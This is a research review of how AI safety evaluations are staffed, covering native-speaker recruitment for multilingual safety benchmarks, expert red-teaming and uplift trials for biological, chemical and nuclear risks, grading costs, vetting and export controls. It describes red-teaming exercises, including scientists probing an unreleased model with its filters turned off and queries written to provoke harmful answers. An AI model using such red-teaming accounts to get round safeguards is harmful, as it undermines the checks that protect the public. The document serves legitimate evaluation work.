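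A team with money or a network can still recruit an unbalanced group. For AraSafe, an Arabic safety benchmark, 110 native speakers from eight countries supplied 12,000 prompts, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A test like that might do little to protect a Moroccan user, since Arabic dialects differ so much. AfriHate had a different problem, with fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of its languages, which is a small basis for testing anything.

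| Project | Languages | Who did the work | Scale or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore challenge, 2024 (in person) | English and 8 others | Experts chosen with partner institutes | About 6 testers and 1 annotator per country |
| Singapore challenge, 2026 | English and 12 others | Nominees of partner institutes | 5 nominees requested per country |
| Aya red-teaming | 8 | Paid native speakers | About 900 prompts per language |
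| MENLO | 47 varieties | Screened native speakers from each region | At least 3 annotators per item, 1–2 experts per language |
| RTP-LX | 28 | Professional transcreators | $19–54 an hour |
| AfriHate | 15 | Native speakers, through more than 20 institutions | About 5,000 items per language on average |
| AraSafe | Arabic | Native speakers from 8 countries | 110 people, 12,000 prompts |

### Capability tests reach languages that safety tests miss

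Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks were mainly about low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks, which test what a model can do rather than whether it behaves safely. Mustafa and Wu conclude that collecting data from native speakers of these languages is better established in capability research than in safety research.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The review was about safety and included the capability benchmarks as examples of method, so 9 out of 10 doesn't show what is typical of capability research, most of which is in English. Mustafa and Wu's scores also complicate the claim about native data. On a scale from 0 to 2, the capability benchmarks averaged 0.90 for using text written by native speakers, slightly below the safety benchmarks' 1.07. The two reviewers agreed poorly when they scored this item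 independently, so the difference may mean nothing, but it doesn't favour the capability benchmarks.

Capability benchmarks involved speakers more than safety benchmarks did. They averaged 1.20 for community validation, against 0.78 for safety benchmarks, on a scale that runs from no involvement to taking part throughout the design. Native speakers did at least some review for every capability benchmark in the comparison, including AmericasNLI, which tests language understanding in Indigenous languages of the Americas. Safety benchmarks barely cover those languages. BharatBench, another capability benchmark, used in-house linguists for 22 Indian languages, and Mustafa and Wu note that no one has attempted anything on that scale for a safety benchmark in Indian languages.

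For many languages without a good safety test, someone has already recruited fluent speakers to work on AI, but safety researchers may not know them. AfriQA, a question-answering benchmark, and AfriHate both drew on Masakhane, yet Mustafa and Wu observe that the two belong to largely separate bodies of research. Some people who help with a question-answering benchmark in Hausa would no doubt refuse to spend a week on threats and slurs, and some would need training. But having their names would still give a safety team a much better start.

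### What developers disclose

The largest AI companies could afford any of these routes, but it is hard to tell from outside which ones they use because, as Yong and colleagues found, few developers describe multilingual red-teaming in their reports. Before the 2024 challenge, IMDA struggled even to establish which languages each model supported. Meta disclaimed support for Korean in Llama, while Anthropic made no claims about Claude's proficiency in any language. IMDA recommended that developers state each model's proficiency clearly and either employ people with the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge or hire organisations that have it.

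If a developer reported advertising for Khmer speakers and finding nobody suitable, that would be good evidence of a shortage of people. Leaving Khmer out without explanation is weaker evidence, because the reason could equally be cost or lack of interest.

### Are there too few people, or too little recruitment?

Catalan (2025), in *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation*, argues that native speakers who can evaluate AI output are scarce, partly by inferring that a language with few datasets will probably have few evaluators too. That doesn't follow, as Bengali shows. Catalan also cites a team that built translation software for Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese, three languages of Spain, and couldn't check the grammar or meaning of its output because none of its members spoke them. This doesn't show that the team couldn't have hired speakers.

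Other evidence points more strongly to a real shortage. IMDA had government backing and a respected institute in every country, but it still found that identifying, training and checking annotators took significant resources. Anyanwu and colleagues had similar trouble finding qualified Yoruba speakers. In a joint exercise, several countries' AI safety institutes chose languages they could staff, which suggests that even governments' plans depend on the people they already have.

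The shortage is most plausible where reviewers need expertise beyond the language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that tests of weapons risks require deep knowledge of the science as well as native fluency. The Forum wants native speakers to do the probing themselves and calls for investment in training more people with both skills. Its case is convincing for weapons science but doesn't apply to hate speech or stereotypes, where most multilingual testing takes place.

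Kennedy and colleagues describe a shortage of red-teaming skill rather than language skill. They write that the people who can carry out expert red-teaming at scale mostly work for AI companies. But they also argue that public exercises can draw capable testers from a whole country or region, and that this approach would suit most countries developing AI. Several of them helped to organise these exercises, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the Singapore results support it. After a short training session, linguists and sociologists with little or no background in AI produced more than a thousand accepted findings in half a day. This suggests that people can learn the basics of prompting a model for bias in an afternoon, far less time than the years it takes to become fluent in Thai. If so, it makes sense to find Thai speakers first and train them afterwards.

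For languages with millions of speakers, the evidence suggests that the shortage is mostly a failure of recruitment. When IMDA asked institutions in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar for testers, it got them. Burmese volunteers had earlier withdrawn from the Aya project, but IMDA's experience shows that Burmese testers were still available. It doesn't prove that an institution's support would have kept the Aya volunteers, because different people took part under different conditions. A country that can supply five people for half a day of testing also may not be able to supply two for the weeks of careful grading that a serious safety study needs.

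### Pay and working conditions

Many speakers who could do the work may have little reason to take it. According to Catalan, crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk pay people per job and rarely put them in touch with the researchers, so workers serve as outsourced labour and seldom become long-term collaborators. Zooniverse, which recruits volunteers for research, had only two language projects in February 2025. Catalan proposes a platform where speakers would set their own terms, asking for money, an acknowledgement or authorship of the resulting paper. They would also earn more valuable badges for work on languages with few evaluators.

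The platform exists only as a design, and Catalan hasn't tested whether it would attract anyone. It would also need changes before it could be used for safety testing, because all the rated text would become public. That is reasonable for ordinary translations but reckless for answers about weapons. Still, the bargaining power it offers addresses a real problem. A Yoruba speaker with a linguistics degree has other ways to earn a living, so a few cents per item or a certificate of thanks is a poor offer for reading abusive text.

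Paying native speakers properly wouldn't be very expensive. At the rates paid for RTP-LX, the 160 hours of reading per language in the earlier example would cost $3,040 to $8,640, or about $30,000 to $86,000 for ten languages. These figures leave out recruitment, training and management, which IMDA found demanding. The rates were also for rewriting text, not grading answers. Even five times the cost would be trivial for a company that trains leading models, though it could be most of a grant for a university group.

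For languages with a few thousand speakers, better pay may not be enough to recruit enough reviewers. There may be only a handful of people who are fluent, literate in the language, comfortable with the software and willing to read harmful text. AmericasNLI suggests that researchers can find some speakers even for languages that most AI projects ignore. Nobody seems to have tried to find out whether they could find enough for independent grading.

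## How are hazardous-science experts found and used?

A test team can't find virologists with an open call, the way it might find Yoruba speakers, because the work takes years of training in one branch of biology. It is also hard to estimate how many people could do it, because any count depends on who qualifies, and Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC-Bench* that there is no consensus on who exactly is an expert. Developers often reach these people through specialist organisations, contractors and government bodies.

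### Who does the work

Developers' staff help design the tests but often hire outside firms for scientific expertise. Amazon staff worked with Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses national-security risks from AI, on *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the 2026 study in which non-experts wrote attack plans for experts to grade. Anthropic split the work among more firms in a 2025 trial of whether its Claude model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic found participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Each group had only eight to ten people, who had up to two days for the task.

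Outside specialists also write the questions. The biology tests in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) include work by SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific, whose test remains unpublished. SecureBio, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also assesses models before release. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio speaker calls it one of the few organisations trying to establish what models can do in biology. Although SecureBio is describing itself, the claim is plausible because its tests appear in several developers' reports.

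Governments employ some of the experts who are hardest to hire. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, among the company's biosecurity partners. Such institutions can use staff who already have security clearance.

The word "expert" covers people with very different knowledge. In its report on the Nova models, Amazon (2025) describes ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, as a team of more than 150 subject-matter experts, who wrote over 9,700 prompts in 20 categories. For radiological and nuclear risks, Nemesys used eight experts, who worked in two teams on two scenarios over a six-hour planning cycle. The combined headcount alone would greatly overstate how many people examined nuclear risks.

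### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters that normally block hazardous biology queries turned off. Three of SecureBio's scientists questioned the models by hand for about 22 hours in total, an average of about seven hours each. All three had PhDs, and between them they had 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. SecureBio ran its standard tests over the same period.

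The manual work produced evidence that would be hard to get from a standard test. One scientist gave a model a research aim and a set of samples and asked it to propose experiments. The proposals largely matched a real, then unpublished study, so the model is unlikely to have copied them. In another conversation, the model misread a paper and kept defending its wrong conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. A grader who didn't know the literature might well have accepted that conclusion.

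The filters were disabled, but the models still refused many of the scientists' requests. Two of the three scientists worked in areas of virology where refusals made it hard to tell how much the models knew. OpenAI had therefore obtained some very rare expertise that the testers couldn't fully use. SecureBio also didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and left that question open.

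For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, the testers also had a version that didn't refuse requests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics used this version for their manual assessment. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. By providing such a version, a developer can get more from each expert hour with little extra effort. In the April assessment, this might have helped more than adding a fourth virologist.

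### Finding experts for a baseline

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, needed experts for a different purpose. Their benchmark, ABC-Bench, tests AI agents (models that can use software tools) on three biology tasks. Two are designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. The third concerns the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and the team withheld its prompt because it could be misused.

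To establish an expert baseline, the team recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. The team checked their CVs and told them not to use AI. To look for violations, it used the screenshot feature of Upwork, a freelance site, and compared the biologists' work with AI answers.

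The biologists spent 175 hours on the tasks and produced 34 scored submissions. The table compares their average scores with those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the eight models in the study.

| Task | Scored submissions | Experts' mean score | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 33% | 94% |
| The task on DNA-order checks | 13 | 22% | 78% |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 20% | 100% |

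Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median expert, although three refused the task on DNA-order checks. The experts' scores probably understate what they can do. Biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, but the benchmark required them to write a program. Several made coding errors, and the team suspects that feedback on their first task would have improved their work on later ones. The samples are also small. With nine submissions, changing one person's score from zero to 100% would raise the average by 11 percentage points.

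A model's ranking against experts therefore depends heavily on who took the test and how many questions they answered. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test, but SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, the one expert who beat the model had answered only two questions.

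Recruiting the biologists seems to have been fairly cheap. They received $200 for up to five hours, or at least $40 an hour, which is within the range that the RTP-LX benchmark paid people to adapt text into other languages. Biologists who can program don't appear to be especially scarce. The shortage is more likely to affect work that requires experience with a particular hazard or permission to see sensitive material.

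### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project

Nemesys and another firm, Frontier Design Group, used experts at almost every stage of a project on bacterial threats. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how they began with a framework of what an attacker would have to do. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft and identified the tasks an attacker would face, which the researchers combined into a list of 117 tasks. The experts' current or former employers included the White House, the FBI and Johns Hopkins University.

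Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and the researchers cut these to 1,361. The non-experts, mostly graduate students or people with similar backgrounds, had little or no technical training in biology. The team recruited them because a novice asks different questions from a microbiologist. This was a sensible use of scarce experts, since more than half of the writers didn't need specialist knowledge, but every task still had at least one expert writing questions for it.

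*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team gathered over 7,000 candidate prompts by writing new ones, red-teaming and searching existing tests. The team kept 1,010, about one in seven, after removing duplicates and prompts that were poor indicators of uplift.

The team then tried the prompts on an openly available model. The answers were too long and open-ended for software to grade, so 15 experts graded them. Some had PhD-level backgrounds in microbiology or related sciences, while others knew about biological defence or covert operations. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that each expert received about 200 to 400 of the 942 answers and rated them on five scales, including accuracy and completeness.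 That makes 3,000 to 6,000 readings in total. Assuming five minutes per reading, each expert would have worked for 17 to 33 hours.

Software problems took up some of that time. Three of the experts tried a prototype grading tool that sometimes skipped items, and all three eventually switched to the older tool. The team had prepared a backup for each expert, so they didn't have to repeat their work.

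The team also discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. They found that this changed the medians by less than 2%, so it probably did little harm here. But the rule is risky for such a mixed panel. If four people think an answer is accurate and the only microbiologist who has used the technique thinks it is wrong, the rule may remove the most useful score.

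### What one question costs

Complaints about the cost of expert review date back at least to the period of GPT-4, when they led to RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a study that used software to grade laboratory protocols written by models. ABC-Bench gives a price for expert time, but estimating the cost of a single question also requires assumptions.

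Suppose an expert takes three hours to write a short, difficult question, a second expert takes an hour to review it, and three others each spend half an hour answering it for the baseline. Suppose also that half of the questions survive review, which is close to the 46% that survived the first cut in the bacterial project, where many of the writers weren't experts. Each usable question then requires two drafts and two reviews on average. The table gives the cost at ABC-Bench's minimum of $40 an hour and at $150, an assumed rate for a vetted consultant.

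| Step | Expert hours per usable question | Cost at $40 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing two drafts | 6 | $240 | $900 |
| Reviewing both drafts | 2 | $80 | $300 |
| Three baseline answers | 1.5 | $60 | $225 |
| Total | 9.5 | $380 | $1,425 |

SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions. On these assumptions, a test of that size would cost about $122,000 to $459,000, which a large developer could easily afford, and take about 3,060 hours of expert time. If only ten suitable people were available, each would have to work full-time for nearly eight weeks, and few working scientists could be away from their jobs that long.

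The baseline accounts for a larger share of the cost when tasks are longer. ABC-Bench's baseline took an average of 58 hours of expert time for each of its three tasks, compared with the 1.5 hours assumed for a short question.

How a test is graded also affects how much expert time it needs. Once experts have written a question with an answer that software can check, a developer can use it on every new model with almost no further expert time. The bacterial benchmark needs experts to grade each new model's answers. At five minutes per reading, repeating the pilot would take 250 to 500 hours and cost between $10,000 and $75,000. Ackerman and colleagues accept that this is slower than automatic grading but argue that it takes far fewer resources than red-teaming. Expert grading also avoids publishing a list of correct answers, which could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data.

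### What narrows the pool

Scientific training is highly specialised. The fields that SecureBio lists for its three scientists include virus evolution, immunity to viruses and gut bacteria. The list doesn't include toxins, which are also potential biological weapons. The three may still know a good deal about toxins, but their combined years of experience are a poor guide to which subjects they could judge with confidence.

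Vetting excludes some people who have the right knowledge. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their list of 117 tasks to vetted users because, taken together, the tasks could serve as a blueprint for an attack. This is reasonable, but it means fewer outsiders can check the list for mistakes. Government clearance can take months, and export-control law may limit which foreign nationals can take part. A developer that offers access for only a week can therefore use only people who have already passed the checks.

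A short testing period also makes it harder to correct a poor choice of experts. If a model is unexpectedly good at some branch of chemistry, a team with several months could look for a specialist in it, but a team with eight days will probably have to rely on whoever is already under contract. Developers could reduce this problem by vetting a larger group of experts between releases and paying them to remain available, even if most of them weren't used in any given test.

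Secrecy agreements probably put off other candidates. In their paper on the framework, Ackerman and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models gave a lot of help with the operational side of a biological attack, but they cannot describe the work because of non-disclosure and security concerns. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The evaluation covered software tasks, and the terms for hazardous biology are unlikely to be looser. An academic scientist whose career depends on publishing may have little interest in work that a company can keep private.

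The small number of organisations involved also creates conflicts of interest. Gary Ackerman, Brandon Behlendorf and Theodore Wilson of Nemesys worked on both the bacterial benchmark and Amazon's study. SecureBio writes tests that developers cite in their reports and also assesses those developers' models. Both organisations have reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products they examine, though neither arrangement implies dishonesty. SecureBio follows published principles for independent assessment that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It also says it kept control of its methods when testing GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. These precautions help, but they don't increase the number of other assessors available.

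A small group can also share blind spots. Ackerman and colleagues know of nobody developing these benchmarks who has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the work depends on past cases and deduction. If the same few people write the questions and grade the answers, they may not notice an attack route that none of them has considered.

### Biology, chemistry, and radiological and nuclear work

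Amazon's 2026 study recruited experts in all four fields, which allows a direct comparison between them. Technical experts needed an advanced or completed PhD in the field, specific expertise in CBRN weapons or, for the radiological and nuclear parts, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor. The study also used 32 operational experts, who knew about terrorism, organised crime or security and worked across several fields. Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. When their scores differed too much, one or two more experts joined them.

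The study lists 12 technical experts for chemistry, 12 for biology, 11 for radiological work and 11 for nuclear work. Adding the operational experts brings the count to 78, but the study gives a total of 67. Counting the same 11 people for both radiological and nuclear work would explain the difference, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* confirms that the two groups were largely the same people.

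The overlap between the radiological and nuclear graders greatly increased their workload. The group sizes imply about 180 plans each in chemistry, biology and nuclear work, and about 160 in radiological work. With two technical readings per plan, the chemists and biologists would have read about 30 plans each, while the 11 people covering both radiological and nuclear work would have read about 62 each. The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological part, so its most important finding depended on some of the graders with the most to read. Amazon changed the model and the content filters before wider release, and then tested again. Retesting with experts adds to their workload, and the study lists the cost of human graders as one of its main limitations.

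Biology seems to have the best-developed supply of testers, because specialist organisations such as SecureBio maintain tests and employ scientists to probe models. Chemistry may be easier to staff than its few specialist tests suggest, because industry employs many chemists and some questions about chemical hazards have standard answers. Amazon describes a test of 1,810 prompts on the NFPA diamond, the coloured label that rates a chemical's dangers. Such a test needs few expert graders, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out a difficult procedure.

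Nuclear work has an additional obstacle because US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, even if the person who produced it has never worked for the government. Only people with clearance can lawfully obtain the official answer to a question about weapon design, and they can't put it in a test that an ordinary company will run. Even marking a model's answer as correct might confirm a secret. Amazon's nuclear exercise covered acquiring and moving material but not building a weapon, so experts from civilian reactors could plausibly judge much of it. Questions about weapon design require cleared staff at a government laboratory, and outsiders may never see more than the conclusion.

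## Who can review hazardous science in a low-resource language?

The Frontier Model Forum calls for both scientific knowledge and native fluency for every language in a CBRN test programme, in designing the tests as well as grading the answers. Its July 2026 brief doesn't estimate how many people have both. The Forum's members would have to pay these people, so they have little reason to exaggerate the need, although a shortage would also give them an excuse to test mostly in English.

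### Why local knowledge matters

One of the Forum's reasons is that local conditions affect how much an answer would help an attacker. Information that would be almost useless elsewhere may help considerably in a country that does little to control access to biological materials. A scientist in Boston who reads a perfect translation might wrongly assume that suppliers in that country screen their buyers.

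Measuring uplift also takes local knowledge. The Forum proposes a baseline for each language, based on web searches in that language. So little scientific material is online in Hausa that almost any competent answer would look like a big improvement. But someone with enough training to use the answer can probably search in English too, in which case a Hausa-only baseline would exaggerate the uplift. A reviewer who knows how scientists in northern Nigeria study and work could choose a more realistic baseline.

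The Forum adds that English-only tests may underestimate a model because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. This argument supports testing in Russian or Japanese, which have large scientific literatures, much more strongly than testing in Hausa. A better reason to test in low-resource languages is that a model's safeguards may be weaker in them.

### How the pool shrinks

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 500 scientists are qualified to judge a certain kind of biological risk. Of these, 2% read the language natively, 30% of those readers can pass vetting, and 20% of the vetted readers are free during the test:

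500 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.6

The pool falls from 500 people to 10, then to 3, and then to an expected 0.6. If each of the 10 readers independently has a 6% chance of being both vetted and free, the chance of finding nobody is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The chance of finding at least two, which the team needs to measure disagreement, is about 12%.

The calculation is right only if 30% of the scientists who read the language would pass vetting. A team is more likely to know the pass rate for all its scientists, and the rate for native readers is probably lower because vetting covers foreign ties. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes US arms rules under which employers can screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with people from those countries, and business or financial links. A scientist who grew up speaking Pashto may well have relatives in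 Afghanistan, whereas a Welsh speaker's relatives are mostly in Britain. If only 10% of native readers could pass, the expected number would fall to 0.2, and the chance of finding nobody would rise to about 82%.

Vetting and availability are also linked. The few people who have passed vetting are likely to be in demand from several developers and their own government, which would reduce the 20%.

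Recruiting where people speak the language would greatly increase the share of recruits who read it. Most biologists at a university in Kano, in northern Nigeria, probably know Hausa. But they would be foreign nationals with foreign employers, so an American company would have more trouble vetting them. For languages spoken mainly outside the United States and its close allies, 0.6 is therefore more likely too high than too low.

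### Export controls

American law treats releasing controlled information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in San Francisco. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that prompts, model answers and test reports can fall under this "deemed export" rule. Permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests within weeks.

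Two sets of rules apply, and they treat a reviewer's nationality differently. The table combines Bloomfield and colleagues' account with definitions from Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

| | Export Administration Regulations | International Traffic in Arms Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | State |
| Biological information covered | Non-public technical information about listed pathogens and toxins | Technical data about agents designed or modified for military use |
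| Who needs permission | Often not nationals of the 43 Australia Group countries; most others do | Almost every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians |
| Nationality that counts | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every past or present citizenship, and permanent residency |

No African country belongs to the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. A Nigerian who has become British counts as British under the US Commerce Department's rules, but as both Nigerian and British under the State Department's. The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. An American company may therefore find it much easier to use a Nigerian-born virologist with a green card as a reviewer than an equally good one in Lagos, although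 security vetting could still be a problem.

Developers can avoid some of the delay by planning ahead, because both departments can issue permissions that last several years for named people. However, according to Just Security, each Commerce Department application covers only one foreign person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the department decides. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run CBRN tests without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues want a narrower exemption for approved organisations. They give no example of a test that lost a reviewer because of the rules, so it is hard to say how much damage the rules have done. They add that export law also gives companies a reason to test, because a company could break the law if its public model passes controlled information to foreign users.

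Reviewers can also lose access to the model without warning. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but for those 18 days even a thoroughly vetted foreign reviewer couldn't have tested either model.

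### A translator and a scientist

A team that can't find one person with both skills can pair a scientist with a translator. With the same invented figures, dropping the language requirement would raise the number of vetted and available scientists from 0.6 to 30. Finding a translator who could pass vetting would still be difficult, but much easier than finding a bilingual virologist.

The translator can catch comprehension failures, and the scientist can judge whether a procedure would work, but some mistakes will escape both. In French, for example, *levure* can mean yeast or, more loosely, baking powder. A translator who doesn't bake might write "yeast" in a recipe that says to put the cake straight in the oven. A baker reading the English would decide the recipe was wrong, although the original would have worked. The same could happen with a laboratory procedure, especially in a language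 without settled technical terms. A translator might also turn a vague instruction into a precise one, making the answer look more dangerous than it was.

The pair may also lack local knowledge. The nearest evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, in which software grades answers against criteria written by doctors. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine translation of 79 HealthBench cases into Japanese with a version that Japanese doctors had corrected and adapted. For a chest pain case from Brazil, the translated criterion required the model to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. The adapted criterion required Japan's number (119) instead, and 48 of the same 54 answers met it.

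Where the conversation was identical, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Regrading unchanged criteria altered 7.3% of verdicts, so part of that difference is noise. The ranking of the models changed little, so a team that looked only at the ranking could easily have missed the problem. Japanese is a well-resourced language, and a human translator would surely have noticed a Brazilian phone number. But in five criteria, reviewers found subtler foreign assumptions that a specialist had missed, such as a Japanese name attached to a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

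An earlier study suggests that answer keys need more local knowledge than questions do. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of HealthBench's conversations suited Japan without changes, but only 39% of the grading criteria did. An AI model made these classifications, and the study reports no check by doctors, so the figures are rough. If hazardous science follows the same pattern, a team could translate many of its questions but would need a local expert to help write the answer key. For instance, a local scientist could explain how laboratories in their country obtain supplies, without seeing the hazardous answers.

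Pairing a translator with a scientist is also slow. If a team has 100 answers of 600 words each and the translator writes 300 words an hour, the translation would take 200 hours. The scientist, at five minutes per answer, would need a little over eight. If they sat together while the translator read each answer aloud in English, they might finish an answer in 15 minutes, or the whole set in 25 hours each. A bilingual scientist could review the whole set alone in about eight hours. For live probing, the pair would have to work together, since nothing else is practical, but this would use up much of a short test window like the week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

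Pairing also adds a security risk, because the translator reads all the dangerous material and could leak it even without understanding it. The Frontier Model Forum warns about translators, machine-translation services and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for such material. A team could run translation software on its own secure computers, but that software may be poor in the languages where the team needs help. Translations of leaked questions could also end up in a model's training data, where a search for the English text wouldn't find them.

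Pairing a scientist with a translator is still much better than having a scientist work from raw machine translation or asking a fluent speaker to guess at the science. Having the two sit together seems worth the extra scientist hours, because the scientist can ask whether a word has another meaning and the translator can say when the original is vague.

### Two projects that combined the skills

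Google's Amplify Initiative shows that experts who know neglected languages will work on AI safety. Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda ran it with researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. Rashid and colleagues (2025) report in *Amplify Initiative* that they trained 259 people and that 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 queries designed to provoke harmful answers. The queries were in English, Luganda, Swahili, Chichewa, Igbo, Akan and Nigerian Pidgin.

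More than 60% of the queries were in English, and the other six languages together had roughly 3,000. The project also collected queries without systematically testing models on them, so it shows that experts will write tests but provides little evidence about grading. Health had the most queries, at 2,076, but many of these concerned misinformation or unequal access to care. Few of the skills involved would help someone judge work with a dangerous pathogen.

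Experienced professionals were often too busy to take part, so the team recruited younger people with advanced degrees and at least three years' work experience, and the quality of the queries fell slightly. Team members also struggled to check queries in Luganda and Igbo because there are few digital dictionaries and language tools. The tests therefore still needed review by competent people other than their writers.

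HealthBench was larger. According to HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties and were proficient in 49 languages. The 49 are languages the doctors know, and HealthBench may not test all of them. The average of about five doctors per language is also misleading, since some doctors speak several languages and some languages probably had only one doctor.

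Other researchers have used doctors to grade answers in low-resource languages. For *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two medical experts proficient in each language independently graded answers to HealthBench questions in Swahili, Yoruba, French, Japanese and Korean. They graded only 60 answers per language, from two models. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the models did better in English. Still, the study shows that a research team can find two medical experts who read Yoruba, at least for a small job.

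### Would this work when reviewers need vetting?

Reviewers for hazardous science are harder to find in low-resource languages than medical reviewers. Doctors and nurses work in every country, and many speak to patients in local languages every day. Virologists are much rarer and often publish in English, so one who grew up speaking Igbo may never have discussed laboratory work in it. Test teams should check technical fluency separately from general fluency, perhaps by asking candidates to explain a harmless procedure to another scientist in the language.

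Recruiting through local universities, as Amplify did, could work for vetted reviewers, but other parts of the project depended on openness. Contributors trained and wrote on an Android app, and the team published their queries and credited them as authors. A CBRN programme would need secure computers, could publish little and might have to keep its reviewers' names secret. It would have to pay more to make up for some of these restrictions. Fear of repercussions may also deter reviewers. Some Ugandan participants worried about writing queries on sexual orientation, and a biologist might worry at least as much about keeping questions on weapons.

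Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to correct. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for good first-aid advice, and others both rewarded and penalised stopping a medicine. Outsiders could find these errors because OpenAI had published the test. Only one or two people might be able to find similar errors in a secret Hausa test, and they might be the people who wrote it. Even two qualified people may disagree. Before the Japanese team resolved their differences, pairs of doctors grading the same answers agreed on about 76% of judgements, with a kappa of only 0.51.

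The Forum's most practical suggestion is to work through national AI safety institutes, which could bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. A country could vet its own scientists, who wouldn't have to satisfy an American employer. Kenya's government has already joined a multilingual test led by Singapore, so Swahili might be a good language to start with. The developer would still have to give a foreign institute access to its model. The Commerce Department's rules include an exception for some government agencies working with the United States or its allies on biological defence, but the State Department's rules include little that is comparable.

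For languages whose countries have no such institute, training more people, as the Forum calls for, may be the only lasting solution. Funding doctorates for native speakers who already study biology is more realistic than teaching virologists a language such as Hausa. Even so, the first graduates would be several years away and would have to pass vetting.

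## What do audits require and disclose about their staff?

Rules on who may test or audit a leading AI model deal mostly with scientific and technical expertise. The most detailed are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. These rules are in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them.

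### Qualifications under the European Code

Companies that sign the Code agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
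- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or something comparable if the field is new

The examples are illustrative, so a good tester with an unusual background could qualify. SecureBio's three virologists would easily meet the standard. The examples don't include fluency in the language of the test.

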